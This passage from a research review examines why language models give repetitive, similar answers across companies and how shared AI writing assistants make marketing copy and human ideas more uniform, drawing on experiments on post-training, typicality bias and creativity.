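Instruction tuning could still have been the cause, so Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. When they asked for metaphors about those topics, the model still produced one image more than any other for four of the five, although none of those images appeared in the examples.

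In the next experiment, the model was trained on one example per topic to plant a particular image. An image that was already the model's most common rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, while one that had ranked sixth reached only 1% to 12%. Implausible images drawn from food didn't take hold at all. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

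Finally, they tested three base models with no post-training. When they asked plainly for a metaphor about time, the answers varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Metaphors for hope were much less uniform, and each model's most common image appeared in about a third of its answers or less.

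If a base model already repeats itself this much, typicality bias can't make it much more repetitive. Squaring the probabilities would raise an image's probability from 87% to at least 98%. The bias could increase repetition more on a topic like hope.

### Where the earlier origin is doubtful

Fortier and colleagues suggest that repetition may follow from training a model to make its text as likely as possible. But a model does best on that objective by matching how often each continuation occurs in its training text, so it should use stock phrases only as often as writers do. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain why a model's answers vary less than human writing. The opening "Sure! Happy to help." may matter more, because chatbots begin answers this way and recent base models were probably trained on many chatbot answers found online. They may therefore be imitating older, post-trained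 models. Fortier and colleagues raise a related possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others before its answers converged, but they did not analyse the training text.

Their claim that instruction tuning can't introduce a new favourite is also too strong. In their own experiment, the model learned an implausible image for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Real training sets can repeat a pattern far more often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

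*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this point. It measures variety across 15 tasks in three lines of models trained from the Olmo 3 7B base model. The Think line learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line skipped instruction and preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety.

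| Line | Change after instruction tuning | Change after preference tuning | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

So the same training stage can reduce variety a lot or very little, depending on the data and on how much variety is left after earlier stages. Instruction tuning doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can move a model towards the variety of the target data, whether the model starts with too little variety or too much.

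*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes collapse by itself. An answer that comes up more often is also rewarded more often, which can make it more common still, even if other answers are just as good. This may happen in some settings, but RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

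Some of a base model's variety comes from wrong answers and isn't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the lost variety came from losing wrong answers and how much from right answers becoming less varied. Reduced variety among right answers accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test.

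Their results on story writing are closer to commercial copy. The effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the Think and Instruct models, even though the Think model's stories used a much wider vocabulary. A firm could therefore receive copy that shares few phrases with a competitor's but makes the same point. An AI judge preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. However, AI judges may share the raters' taste for the familiar, and the people who compared poems for West and Potts were much more divided.

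### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Rusia and colleagues call the post-training account the dominant one. The two accounts are partly compatible, since typicality bias can only raise the probability of answers that were already likely in the base model. They differ on how much of the repetition would remain if raters had no such bias.

The most direct test would be to train one base model twice with the same examples and raters, but remove the bonus for familiarity from the reward in one run. If the model trained without the bonus wrote much more varied slogans, typicality bias would be an important cause. If its slogans were almost as repetitive, the cause would lie in the base model or the example answers. Repeating the chatbot-style prompt on base models trained only on text from before late 2022, when chatbots became widespread, would help distinguish between these two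 possible causes.

There is also no human comparison. If most people asked for a metaphor about time also wrote about a river or a thief, the models would only be reproducing an ordinary human habit.

For now, the Olmo 3 results suggest that preference ratings alone don't explain the repetition, because so much variety disappears before developers use those ratings. Post-training as a whole still seems to have a large effect, since the base model gives far more varied answers to ordinary requests. The most likely explanation is that most of the favourite answers come from base models and post-training makes them much more frequent, by an amount that depends on the developer's data.

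### The same trade-off in image generators

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. Different noise leads to a different picture, just as different random draws lead to different text. Two common practices narrow the range of pictures.

Guidance makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. In the usual version, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

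guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

When w is 1, the result is just the prediction with the prompt. Larger values push the picture towards the features that distinguish images matching the prompt from images in general. The program's chance of producing a given picture is roughly proportional to p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w, where p(prompt | picture) is the probability that the prompt describes that picture.

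Suppose a coffee roaster asks for a picture of its trade, and three scenes are equally common among images in general: a roasting drum, a farmer picking coffee cherries and a delivery bicycle. If the prompt would fit them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the generator draws them in those proportions when w is 1. When w is 2, the shares become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, as with the slogans. The roasting drum's share grows because it is the most obvious match for the prompt, which isn't quite the same as being the most familiar picture. Users who can adjust w may lower it for more variety, but the pictures will then follow the prompt less closely.

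Aesthetic tuning is closer to the preference tuning of language models. Developers collect ratings of how attractive pictures are, then either continue training the model on the highest-rated pictures or use the ratings as a reward. If they keep a penalty for moving away from the original model, the earlier formula applies, with pictures in place of slogans. Any taste that raters share, such as a preference for warm light or smooth skin, then shows up in pictures for clients who didn't ask for it.

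Averaging the ratings also creates a problem for brands. If half the raters give an unusual style 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, it averages 6 and loses to a style that everyone rates 7. Yet a small firm might do very well with the half who loved it. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in text, where reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when overall quality was comparable.

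*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, links preference learning to "the Midjourney look", the style many people easily recognise in pictures from the popular image generator Midjourney. The mechanism makes that link plausible, but a recognisable look could also come from the training images or from strong guidance. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the same image model before and after aesthetic tuning, with the same prompts and the same value of w.

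## Whether models from different companies give the same answer

A coffee roaster whose slogan resembles a competitor's could try another company's model. How much that helps depends on between-model similarity, or how alike different models' answers to the same request are. If answers from different models are about as alike as repeated answers from a single model, switching helps little.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" measurements

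Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, for things like stories, explanations and ideas. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, and analysed 25 of the models in detail. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between the answers of two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

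The spread of the within-model results implies an average of about 0.86, so answers from two different models were somewhat less alike than two answers from the same model. The size of the difference depended on the pair of models.

Two of the requests were commercial. One was for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching", so a shop that switched from one to the other could have ended up with much the same copy. The other request was for the motto of a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models come from Alibaba, so this match is not evidence of agreement between companies.

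Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and selected the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had kept to its own distinct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reanalysed the study in September 2026, calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The most similar answers therefore came from fewer models than chance would predict, but often from models made by different companies. Nobody has measured the equivalent count for 25 human writers.

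### How much of the similarity comes from the request

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used an AI model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

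So the models agreed on one metaphor, and the second cluster was largely an artefact of flattening the embeddings into two dimensions. Much of the tail of rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several at once. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.9. A user who wants a single line and accepts the first answer will usually get the river from any of the three companies' models.

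Time was also a topic that favoured the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, including love, food and the internet, and answers about time were among the least varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might well favour that comparison too.

Their second objection is to the 0.8 threshold, which Jiang and colleagues compared with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of pairs, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues judged whether ideas differed.

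Some similarity remains above this stricter baseline. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among different-idea pairs. However, those pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so the figure is good evidence of repetition within a model but doesn't measure agreement between companies. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the same as the median for different-idea pairs (0.70 to 0.72). For the least similar pairs of models, answering the same request could therefore account for nearly all of the measured similarity.

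The current version of the original paper is more cautious. It describes the two clusters as "visually prominent regions" of a two-dimensional picture and says that unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale. An earlier version concluded that the remedy had to come from training, but the current one also includes changes to how models sample their answers.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett compared models with people, which the Hivemind study did not do. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (posted in 2025, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026), they gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the first, participants listed creative uses for a common object, such as a fork or a hammer. In the second, they started from a word such as "snow" and wrote whatever word came to mind next, up to 20 times. In the third, they had to list ten words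 as unrelated to each other as possible.

For their main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept one model from each of seven companies so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers, where a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
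| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on the third. A user who saw only one model's list would therefore have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Some of the gap may come from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size. The gap also depends on the human group, who were members of the public taking tests that reward unusual ideas. Professional copywriters working to a client's brief might give much less varied answers.

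In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured agreement by counting identical answers instead of comparing embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree," and repeated each request eight times. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common word made up 58%. Oak was just as dominant when Parikh removed the one-word limit, so the limit didn't create the agreement.

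Parikh compared the models' answers with older records of the first answer that American students gave in the same categories. Oak was the first tree for 31% of the students. In the 14 categories with complete records, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The top answer received an average of 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's first answers, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could, around 2004, but the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it. One-word answers also can't capture tone or style, which matter in advertising.

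### What a firm gains by switching

Parikh scores each answer by how rare it is among the other models' answers, using −log₂ of its share. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2. Choosing among groups of models makes almost no difference on this test, since the leading American developers' models averaged 1.54 bits, Chinese developers' models 1.59, and models sold mainly to businesses 1.56.

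The choice of model matters more. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 scored 1.61 and 3.23. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, against 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5, partly because Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs when asked for a cheese. A firm that switched to Fable 5 would stand apart from users of models that return cheddar, but every other Fable 5 user would get gouda too. A few models are unusual instead because their answers vary widely. This helps to set their users apart from each other, but the difference mostly disappears if the service sets a low temperature.

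When models avoid the most common answer, they tend to choose the same second one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Nike was the most common brand, and Apple made up 89% of the rest. Wenger and Kenett's results also give little reason to switch to another company's model. Five of Meta's Llama models had an average distance of 0.441 on the object test, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from different companies. With so few models, though, their test could easily have missed a modest difference. Parikh found that models from one developer share particular rare answers more often than expected by chance, so the developer has some influence.

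These tests cover words and ideas, and Rusia and colleagues' benchmark of 15 models deals with interface designs.

The gap between answers from different companies' models may also be narrowing. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) grouped 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, by release date and compared only models from different providers. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for lists of uses for an object, but only from 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the 100 Hivemind requests. Longer or more uniformly formatted answers could have contributed to both declines. Parikh found no general trend after separating small models from large ones. OpenAI's, Google's, xAI's and Alibaba's models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's newest models became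 less so.

### Whether a different request helps

A firm can also reword its request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics, with 50 answers each time. Some asked for creativity or told the model to avoid clichés. Another asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised one measure of how many independent directions the pooled answers varied in from 13.8 to 44.8. Each rewording beat the plain request in 79.6% to 91.7% of the comparisons.

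It was less clear whether the ideas became more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but this counts only answers that the labelling model could assign to an idea. The share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

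Rewording the prompt also spread out each model's answers more than it separated the models from each other. Measured by ordinary pairwise similarity, the 15 models' average answers didn't move apart at all. If every roaster adds the line about a startling poet, each model will write more varied slogans, but the models may still favour much the same kinds of slogan.

Wenger and Kenett had a similar result on the object test. In their strongest instructions, they asked for bold, original answers and promised the model $200 for the highest score. The distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Instructions to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the effect may come from giving any unusual instruction. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian. The models named 12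 different fruits instead of four, but three fruits made up 84% of the answers.

### Possible causes of agreement

The usual explanations for similar answers are shared training data and shared methods. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests both, and heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* reports Wenger's suspicion that training on roughly the same internet text makes the models' answers more alike. Neither source presents a test of these explanations. Jiang and colleagues say that they can't establish the cause, and Patel and colleagues can't separate the effects of shared data from those of shared methods or of models learning from one another.

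The overlap in training data between companies is well documented, at least for older models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed developers' published descriptions of their data. They found that early GPT (OpenAI), Llama (Meta) and PaLM (Google) models all used Wikipedia, collections of books and parts of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Developers have disclosed much less since 2023, so outsiders can't measure the overlap between current models.

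It is harder to show that this overlap makes the answers agree. The best evidence comes from base models, which have not had post-training. When Fortier and colleagues prompted three developers' base models in the style of a chatbot, each most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The models differed on nostalgia, with a time machine, a blanket and a ghost as their most common comparisons. Parikh gave base models a short list of the words that the 105 models used most in each category. The base models ranked the most common word first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This fits the idea that models learn their preferences from similar text, although recent base models may also have learned them from chatbot answers on the web.

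Copying common words from the web doesn't fully explain why models give the same answers. The most frequent answer in a category averaged 63% of responses. It would have averaged 12% if models had picked among their answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

Post-training therefore seems to strengthen the agreement, but in at least one case it greatly weakened it. The two DeepSeek versions share a base model, yet their most frequent answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Parikh also followed three open models through each training stage. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the average answer fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after instruction tuning, becoming much more like other models' answers. Some of that drop came from the model learning to answer questions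 at all. Preference tuning then lowered the score only to 2.18, and slightly raised it in one of the other two models.

Similar rating practices are a plausible cause, but the evidence is fairly weak. If raters at every company share a typicality bias, meaning a preference for familiar wording, they will all reward the same wording. But the companies don't publish enough about their raters or instructions to show how similar their practices are, and in these open models most of the change came before preference training began.

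Instruction tuning could also spread favourites between companies, because developers often use other models' answers as training examples. In Parikh's most striking case, 46% of all answers to the request "pick a word" were "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 base model never gave that word in 199 valid attempts, but after instruction tuning it did so 14% of the time. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million training examples, and in examples of tool use, a simulated random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. One model's favourite could plausibly reach another this way, but no experiment removed those examples to see whether the habit disappeared. Training on AI text doesn't always make a model's answers conventional. Microsoft used such text for its earlier Phi models, yet Phi-4 gave the rarest answers of all 105 models.

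AI output can also end up in training data without anyone planning it. Firms publish slogans and web pages that a model wrote, and developers collect them with the rest of the web and train new models on them. Vu and colleagues analysed this loop mathematically in a simple statistical model and ran experiments with language models. They found that a model can learn concepts missing from its own data this way, but that models can also come to perform more alike on tasks they share.

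A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose model A compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and model B does so in 40%. Each developer trains its next model on half its own original data and half the pooled output of both models, in which 60% of answers use the comparison. If the new models reproduce their training mixtures exactly, A's share falls to 70% and B's rises to 50%, which halves the gap from 40 points to 20. The gap stays at 20 points in later rounds because each developer keeps using its own original data. If both developers discarded that data, the gap would close in the first round. In either case, an image that only B had used would start to appear in A's answers, so A could become more varied even as the two models grew more alike.

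Real models don't reproduce their training data so faithfully, and post-training often pushes them further toward the common answer. The size of the effect also depends on how much of the new data comes from AI and how much older human text developers keep. So although the loop works in experiments, its effect on commercial models is still conjecture.

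## What shared writing assistants do to marketing copy and ideas

The comparisons so far have mostly been between texts that models wrote alone. Marketing copy usually also involves a person who writes the request, picks an answer and edits it. People bring different memories, tastes and clients to this work, so they might undo some of the similarity. How much they undo depends on how closely they stick to what the model first gave them.

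### How a suggestion becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the influence of an early suggestion on what a person produces afterwards. A copywriter working alone on an advert for a coffee shop might think of the farm where the coffee grows, the shop's odd opening hours or the owner's grandmother. If an assistant first suggests "your morning ritual", the copywriter can reject it, but improving a decent idea is easier than finding another. Books, colleagues and competitors' adverts also anchor people, but these differ from writer to writer, while writers who share an assistant may all start from the same suggestion.

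Suppose an assistant suggests selling coffee as a morning ritual to half of the roasters who use it, and never gives any other idea twice. If every roaster used its suggestion, two roasters would both choose the ritual 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If only 40% keep the suggestion and the rest think of something unique, the chance falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The roasters' choices remove most of the matches, but one roaster in five still uses the morning ritual, and each of them has many lookalikes.

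Copy can also become more alike without any change in how people think, because writers paste in the assistant's sentences. Experiments have found evidence of both effects.

### Stories with one or five AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured anchoring directly in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

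Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness included qualities such as suitability for the audience and likelihood of publication. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored poorly on a separate creativity test, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI-generated idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories by unaided writers spanned 8.1 points, so these increases amount to about 11% and 9% of that range. The percentages are a rough guide, because the range depends on the two most extreme stories. Offering five ideas instead of one reduced similarity only slightly, perhaps because all the ideas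 came from the same model.

They also measured how close each story was to the AI idea its writer had received. For writers who hadn't received one, they used an idea GPT-4 had given another writer on the same topic, since any two texts on one topic are somewhat alike. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer to the AI idea than those by writers without it. Readers also preferred the stories by writers with access, so each writer had a good reason to use AI.

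### Essays with pasted text

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested an assistant that suggests continuations of the writer's text. They hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Pressing Tab brought up five suggestions, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

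The writers used the two models about equally. They accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked for one, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the finished essays. Padmakumar and He then had another model summarise each essay as a list of main points and measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
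| Average similarity of main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word sequences, as a share of all sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

InstructGPT raised the similarity of the main points by about 8%, while the increase with GPT-3 was too small to distinguish from chance. InstructGPT also had the lowest share of distinct points at all four similarity thresholds the researchers used to decide whether two points were the same. Since people relied on both models to a similar extent, the difference probably comes from the suggestions themselves. This fits the evidence that post-training makes a model's answers less varied.

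The text people typed themselves was no less varied when they had help. The loss of variety came from the sentences the model added, so this experiment is evidence of pasting rather than anchoring. The story experiment may have had a different result because GPT-4 gave people an idea for a whole story before they started writing, whereas the essay writers received only a continuation of their own text.

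### Lists of ideas and a popular castle

An assistant could reduce variety by keeping each user on one line of thought, or by giving different users the same ideas. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. Their 33 participants spent eight minutes on each of four problems, such as making a stuffed toy more fun or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT for two of the problems and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt, for the other two. Each card has a piece of cryptic advice, such as "Turn it upside down."

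With ChatGPT, people produced about 15% more ideas than with the cards, covering 27% more categories. But their ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas (a distance of 0.24, compared with 0.28 with the cards), a moderate difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The ideas within one person's list varied about as much with either tool. So the overlap arose because ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas, and it didn't seem to narrow each person's thinking.

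Editing didn't prevent the overlap either. Only one person copied a whole ChatGPT answer without changing or selecting anything, and about two-thirds had listed their own ideas before using it. But most participants pasted the problem into ChatGPT word for word, which made similar answers more likely.

Anderson and colleagues also did not test people working without a tool, so the difference may have arisen because the cards made ideas more varied, not because ChatGPT made them more alike. The difference barely reached statistical significance. When the researchers sorted the ideas into categories by hand, they found no clear difference between ChatGPT and the cards in how many ideas were unique to one person.

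Ideas overlapped much more when people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% from people without it. Several ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Sharing a product name with a competitor is a more serious problem for a firm than sharing a theme, which may do little harm.

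Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch included the toy task in a reanalysis of other researchers' experiments. They compared how varied people's ideas were when they used ChatGPT and when they used other methods, such as a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, possibly because the task left little room for variety. Participants also tended to write similar prompts, which may have caused some of the convergence.

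### The average effect

The castle is an extreme example. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small average effect. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* gives this effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical work made with AI is more like other people's than about 63% of the works made without it. The scores for works made with and without AI still overlap heavily.

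An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), reported a much larger loss of variety, 0.863 standard deviations, but it combined only six results. The newer figure is a better estimate of the average, though the tasks differ too much for any single average to describe them all.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when people solved a defined problem than when they did very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A marketing brief usually specifies the product, the audience and often the length, so it resembles a defined problem. The effect on marketing copy may therefore be larger than the overall average, although their categories didn't include advertising. They also found signs that ideas stay more alike after people stop using the AI, but they told Dolan that this evidence is preliminary (*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative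 output more uniform*, 2026).

### Campaigns for a lab-grown steak

The experiment closest to everyday marketing work is in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025). The researchers recruited 331 people in the US with work experience in marketing, product management or design. Each had to write a 300- to 400-word campaign for an invented company selling lab-grown ribeye steak. The campaign had to cover positioning, audience, message, advertising channels and measures of success. Everyone received the same company description and the same starting idea, which presented the steak as an ethical choice for meat lovers.

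All participants worked with GPT-4o, but the researchers gave the model different information in each group. The generic assistant received only information about the company and the task. The personalised assistant also received a profile of the user, based on personality and creativity tests, and a summary of an interview about the user's work. A third group unknowingly worked with an assistant that had another participant's profile. The researchers also had the AI write 100 campaigns without human help.

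Kelley and colleagues measured distinctiveness by using GPT-4o to reduce each campaign to a set of short themes, such as "ethical marketing". They then compared the embeddings of those themes with the average for all the campaigns. A higher score means a campaign is further from the average. Because extracting themes removes differences in phrasing, the score measures marketing ideas rather than brand voice.

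| Who wrote the campaigns | Average distinctiveness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 | 26.8–36.7 |
| People with the generic assistant | 53.7 | 48.2–59.2 |
| People with the personalised assistant | 52.3 | 46.8–57.8 |
| People with an assistant personalised for someone else | 56.5 | 51.0–62.1 |

The campaigns that the AI wrote alone were undifferentiated, and an AI judge gave them all 8 out of 10 for quality. People who worked with the same generic model wrote much more distinctive campaigns. But Kelley and colleagues had no group working without AI, because they considered the task too difficult to do unaided. Their results therefore can't show whether the generic assistant made people's campaigns more alike than they would otherwise have been.

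Personalisation made almost no difference to average distinctiveness. It helped only among the campaigns in the top third for quality, where it raised the distinctiveness score by 20.5 points. The personalised campaigns outside the top third were therefore probably less distinctive than the generic ones.

Even the gain in the top third is hard to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned people to assistants, but personalisation raised the AI judge's quality ratings, so the people who reached the top third with one assistant may have differed from those who reached it with another. When 200 experienced professionals compared a sample of the campaigns, they didn't clearly prefer the personalised ones.

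Assistants with someone else's profile produced almost as large a gain in the top third, 15.5 points. If the gain is real, much of it may come from giving the model different information for each user, whether or not it describes them. A firm could similarly give the model its own history or customer letters, which competitors don't have. But the experiment did not test this, and if every firm supplied much the same brand guidelines, the benefit could be small.

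### When AI ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found the opposite effect in a larger experiment, reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024). They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday things such as a tyre or a shoe. About two-fifths of the volunteers came from a newsletter for creative professionals. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas by creativity.

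In the control group, all six examples came from people, usually earlier participants in the same group. Other groups saw a few or many ChatGPT ideas among the human ones, with or without a label. Each new answer became an example for the next participants, and the researchers started over after every 20 people.

Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied answers than the control group. The difference was 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means one group's values are always higher. Among the groups that saw few AI ideas, only the one that saw no labels produced more varied answers than the control group, and the difference was much smaller (0.11). AI ideas had no measurable effect on how creative the individual answers were.

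The control group explains much of this result. Its members kept seeing each other's ideas, and their answers grew more alike as the experiment went on. Ideas from ChatGPT seem to have interrupted that convergence because they came from outside the group. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, the writers without AI saw no examples, so they had no shared material to converge on.

The participants also used the AI differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers looked at a mixture of ideas and then had to come up with their own, whereas the writers in the story experiment asked one model for a starting point. Looking through some AI suggestions, much as the volunteers did, could make a marketing team's work more varied if the team has studied the same competitors for years. But if several teams each ask an assistant for a first draft, as the story writers did, their work could become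 less varied.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) tested a model that asked people questions about their ideas instead of supplying its own. People's revised ideas were more varied than their original ones. In a follow-up study, even people who had repeated exchanges with a model that took the lead did not converge. These findings suggest that homogenization depends on how the assistant takes part.

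### What newer models change

All the experiments with named models used versions that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, so their results describe older versions of products that have since changed a lot. Newer papers don't always test newer models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it examined, but the AI ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4. The differences ranged from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the task and the data.

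There is no clear sign that newer models offer more varied suggestions. Comparisons of successive models by Patel and colleagues and by Parikh showed no general trend towards more variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to avoid obvious ideas. Some prompts and more specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, but different models still gave similar answers, with a strong leaning towards digital and technological solutions.

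How people use the models may matter more. Writers in the older experiments received a short idea, a list or a few sentences, and had to do the rest themselves. If a newer model produces a complete campaign with no obvious flaws, the user has less reason to change it, and the result may be closer to the campaigns that the AI wrote alone for the steak company. But an assistant that draws on a firm's own documents can give each firm a different starting point. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger.

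### Real texts before and after ChatGPT

Some of the largest studies of writing outside the laboratory are about American college admissions essays. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 essays and measured how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection, which they call the diversity growth rate. Each human essay added more new ideas than each GPT-4 essay, so the gap in total ideas widens as the collections grow. They did not compare human essays with essays that applicants wrote with AI help.

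*Impersonal Statements* compared admissions essays from 83,160 applicants before and after the release of ChatGPT. Word choice became more varied, but ideas and themes became more alike, especially among applicants from outside the cultural mainstream. A larger version of the project, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, covers four universities and a sample of 372,793. It proposes that varied wording can hide the growing similarity of ideas.

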